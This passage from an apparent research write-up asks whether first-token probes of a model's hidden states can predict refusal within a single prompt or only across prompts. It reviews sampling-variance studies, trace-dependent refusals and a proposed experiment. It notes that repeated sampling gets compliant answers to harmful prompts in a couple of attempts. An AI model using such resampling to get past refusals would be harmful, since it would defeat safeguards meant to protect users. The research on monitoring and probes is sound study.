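Decoding is greedy at temperature 0, so the changes at that setting come from small numerical differences and from the judge. Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge labelled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. Many other changes involve partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of prompts that changed over 20 responses from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowers the share to 17.8%.

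For Llama 3.1 8B, 92.5% of individual responses had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses to the same prompt. A predictor that always gave each prompt's most common label would therefore be correct for 92.5% of individual responses. This means a signal can look like a good predictor of responses even if it carries no information beyond the prompt.

The variation is concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

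### Within-problem tests in mathematics

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a probe could separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same mathematics problem. The data came from a public collection in which a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe, which reads the hidden states of the last four tokens, and applied it after the model had written four tokens.

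The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published result of 0.84. Within problems it was 0.496, no better than guessing. The within-problem test used the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, which contained 94% of all failures. The within-problem AUROC stayed near chance at all ten points Bulut checked, up to token 512.

These hidden states seem to have held less information about the problem as the text went on. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. Ri and colleagues also found that refusals and compliances were easy to separate at the first thinking token but harder in the middle of the trace. A loss of information about the prompt might explain part of that decline too.

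A probe trained on all the problems together could miss a signal within individual problems. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. This probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately for each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of these three problems, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

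So an early signal about a particular attempt can exist, but it was rare in this model. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Refusal might be different, because a model can commit to refusing in its first sentence, while a mathematical error can occur anywhere in a long solution.

### Repeated samples of refusal

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five thinking traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers for each trace. A language model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers compared how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers from the same trace.

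| Model | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first column gives the kind of starting value that the continuation-variance test lacks. This value is very low for GPT-OSS, so the prompt nearly always determines the outcome. When the prompt leaves the outcome open, the trace determines almost all of it.

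The drop in the other three models is harder to interpret, because a standard deviation from five answers tends to be smaller than one from 25. If a model fully complied with a prompt in 5% of its answers and refused in the rest, regardless of the trace, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.18 with 25 answers to 0.09 with five. This could explain much of the drop in the distilled models and Qwen3, but the effect is too small to explain the drop in GPT-OSS.

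Individual prompts give better evidence that the trace matters. For one request, the Llama distillation gave ten answers after each of five traces. It refused in all ten answers for three of the traces and fully complied in all ten for the other two.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome was settled. They selected 32 prompts per model for which the trace seemed to matter most, and sampled ten new continuations after each sentence of the trace. The variation among continuations often disappeared after the first sentence in the Llama distillation, but declined more gradually in GPT-OSS.

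For the request above, one opening sentence began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how", and its continuations had an average compliance score of 0.98. Another began "Okay, so someone is asking me how", and its continuations averaged 0.00. Both sentences start with "Okay", so a probe on the first token could not have distinguished them.

The sentences diverge at about the same place Zhang and colleagues changed "I" to "the" in the same model, which made its responses much safer. But those words don't fully determine the outcome either. A third sentence on the same request also began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how" and averaged only 0.18.

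On some borderline prompts, this model's opening sentence can describe the particular response, even though its first token can't. The 32 prompts are not a random sample, so we don't know how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What a prompt-level signal is good for

A signal that reflects only the prompt is enough for decisions that should be the same for every response to that prompt. A developer can use the signal to block a request before generation, send the request to a more expensive monitor or choose a safer sampling temperature. For example, the prompt alone determines whether Howard and colleagues' decoding method samples at high temperature.

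Such a signal can also show which prompts need repeated testing. In *The Instability of Safety*, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one compliant response out of 20. For half of those, an attacker would need, on average, about two attempts or fewer to get one. A good prompt-level probe could flag these prompts but not identify which attempt would succeed.

A signal that describes only the prompt can't help choose the safest of several responses to the same prompt, or help decide when to stop a response that is going worse than usual. It also can't establish that a model had decided to refuse before it started thinking. A probe might correctly estimate a 50% chance of refusal from the prompt, while the reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses in a given response.

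### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a within-prompt score for a first-token refusal probe. To measure one, researchers could sample many responses to each prompt and keep the prompts that the model refuses, say, 20% to 80% of the time. They would then sample new responses for the test, because some prompts will have looked borderline only by chance. They would also need prompts on many topics, or requests about copyright could dominate the results.

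For each new response, the researchers would save the hidden state at the end of the prompt and after each of the first few dozen tokens. Judges would label each full response, preferably several times, because labelling errors would push the within-prompt AUROC towards 0.5. The researchers would train the probe on one set of prompts and test it on others, comparing only responses to the same prompt.

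The score should be 0.5 at the end of the prompt, which would be a check on the method. Any improvement after the first token must come from differences in that token. Later scores would show how soon the model's hidden states distinguish the responses, and comparing them with the scores of a classifier that reads only the text so far would show whether the hidden states add anything. We could measure how much each token changes the refusal rate by supplying the different openings and sampling continuations.

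The experiment would not need to be very large. By the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use for random variation, 100 responses to each of 50 prompts that the model refuses half the time would be enough to reliably detect a within-prompt AUROC of about 0.52. With 32 responses per prompt, the number Ri and colleagues collected, 100 such prompts would be enough to reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.53.
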